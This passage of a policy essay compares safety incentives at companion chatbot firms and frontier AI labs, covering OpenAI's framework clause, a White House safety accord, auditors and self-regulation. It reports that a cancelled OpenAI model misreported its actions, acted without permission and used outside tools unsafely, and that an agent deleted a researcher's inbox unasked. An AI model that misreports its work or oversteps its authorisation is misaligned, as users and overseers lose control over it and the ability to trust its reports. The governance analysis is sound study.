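The last column shows whether each feature makes a race more or less likely among frontier labs than among companion firms.

| Feature | Companion apps | Frontier labs | Race at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether buyers notice strictness | Yes, at the first refusal | They notice refusals, but rarely testing or a withheld model | Less likely |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly users, many of them young | Customers, but also outsiders such as victims of cyberattacks | More likely |
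| Whether harm shows up early | Often, in chats that families can read | Sometimes in tests, but the worst could come without warning | More likely |
| Type of customer | Individuals, many of whom pay nothing | Businesses and programmers as well as individuals | Less likely |
| Cost of entry | A few weeks of one person's work | Billions of dollars | Less likely |
| Number of firms | Hundreds | A handful | Less likely |
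| Available intermediaries | App stores and card networks | Nobody who can easily stop a launch | More likely |

These features don't matter equally, so adding up the rows would mean little. Some also have opposing effects. For example, neither cutting safety testing nor doing it carefully directly pleases users. Labs therefore don't face the customer pressure that companion firms face, but customers also won't stop them from cutting tests to save time and money.

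The high cost of entry keeps one-person firms from competing with the leading labs. It does less to keep dangerous abilities scarce, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a fairly capable open model. Having few firms also helps safety less if their capabilities are similar. In the racing model, two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities take almost no precautions.

Apple rejected Grok's updates until xAI changed the app, but no company acts as a similar gatekeeper for frontier models. Even if Apple blocks an update to an iPhone app, the lab can still offer the model on its website or sell it directly to businesses. Chip makers and cloud companies could refuse to supply a careless lab, but they would lose sales.

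The US government has so far chosen a weak role. A June 2026 order lets labs give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the agencies can't block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). California and the European Union have gone further by setting legal duties for developers of advanced models, and OpenAI has published a separate framework on how it meets them. A legal duty on every lab comes closest to an app store's rule, because no lab falls behind its competitors by obeying it.

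### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did, and to help that project instead. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for severe risks, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

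The clause sets four conditions for an adjustment. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI, for a response.

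A clause like this could discourage rivals from loosening their safeguards, since a lab that expects OpenAI to follow has less to gain by going first. It could also lead to the pattern Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others. The duty to announce any change makes this less likely, because a secret change would violate the framework. Companion firms have not promised to announce changes to their system prompts.

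The condition about overall risk works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a weapon, a second model that does the same may add little danger. But if a rival's model takes actions without permission, a second model with the same fault will cause additional accidents. OpenAI could reasonably loosen its rules in the first case, but would have a much weaker justification in the second.

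Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic has since revised that policy. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update as the current framework.

### The cancelled model

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. In internal tests, the model did worse than its predecessor on staying within what the user had authorised and on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

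*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) gives more detail from the Journal's report. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also less lazy than earlier models. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task gets hard.

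OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against a simple race, in which the company would have released the model before a rival could catch up. OpenAI gave up what Gangwar (2026) describes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* as a major expected improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

However, the faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. According to Pearl, OpenAI didn't ship the product because it was faulty. People who let AI agents act for them have good reason to care whether the agents get permission, since one deleted a Meta AI researcher's entire inbox without it. This resembles Tsoy's market, where firms compete to reduce accidents that no customer wants. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

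GPT-6 Astra posed a greater danger to outsiders. OpenAI concluded that, given suitable tools, it could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards instead of withholding it. That may have been the right decision, but the model OpenAI cancelled was the one whose known faults most directly affected its customers.

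### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after that report, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

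1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

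In December, the companies each agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the 31st. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

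The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a lab can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. If each lab writes its own standards, a lab with lax standards could pass its audit while a lab with strict standards fails. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which would help if they chose demanding ones.

Labs will also choose the firms that audit them. New York's drivers chose the garages that tested their cars, and garages with more competitors were more lenient. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a similar reason to be lenient. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although her company sells audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter requirements.

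Self-regulation has worked in other dangerous industries. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, and Responsible Care, a programme for chemical companies. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and punish companies, a power the accord gives nobody.

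OpenAI has gone beyond the accord in some ways. In November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and the arrangements cover how they publish their findings. If these assessments are candid, rivals will have more reason to trust OpenAI, which would make cooperation easier.

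OpenAI has also called for shared rules that would require labs to show that their safeguards work before pushing AI past agreed thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, reports OpenAI's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at some competitive disadvantage. Users rarely notice this kind of restraint, and the evidence for it comes from a company that was asking its rivals to accept limits.

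OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, to give labs a common measure of progress. In the racing model, telling hostile rivals how capable you are makes a disaster more likely. But labs can't enforce a limit on capability without measuring it, so the disclosure could reduce the danger if it leads to an agreement on a limit.

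### How far the comparison holds

The companion market's most worrying lesson for frontier labs is that firms can neglect a safeguard that earns them nothing, even when customers don't object to it. Of the four companion firms that answered eSafety, only Character.AI said it referred users to help over self-harm, although offering a helpline is cheap and few customers would leave an app because of it. Testing frontier models also earns little from most customers, and it costs far more than a helpline message.

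Character.AI also had time to bar teenagers from open-ended chat after families sued it. A lab whose first serious failure was a catastrophe might have no chance to correct its rules afterwards, and suing it would not undo the damage.

Frontier labs' customers don't want danger in the way that some companion users want explicit scenes. Few businesses, for example, would pay for an agent that lies about its work. The leading labs also have large businesses to protect, while the most permissive companion sites have almost nothing to lose. There are few enough leading labs that their leaders could crowd around what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls "a single White House table". Hundreds of companion developers, some of them anonymous, could hardly do the same. However, no Chinese labs have signed the accord, so a common rule for the frontier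 would need a wider agreement.

The comparison between companion chatbot firms and frontier labs works best for refusals. If one lab refuses a security researcher's request, the researcher can send it to another within minutes, just as a role-player can try another app, so labs may feel pressure to loosen their rules on hacking. The comparison is much weaker for testing and release decisions, where labs are mainly tempted to rush. Better evidence on both would come from a lab that withheld a model its customers wanted because the model endangered other people, and kept withholding it after a rival released something similar.
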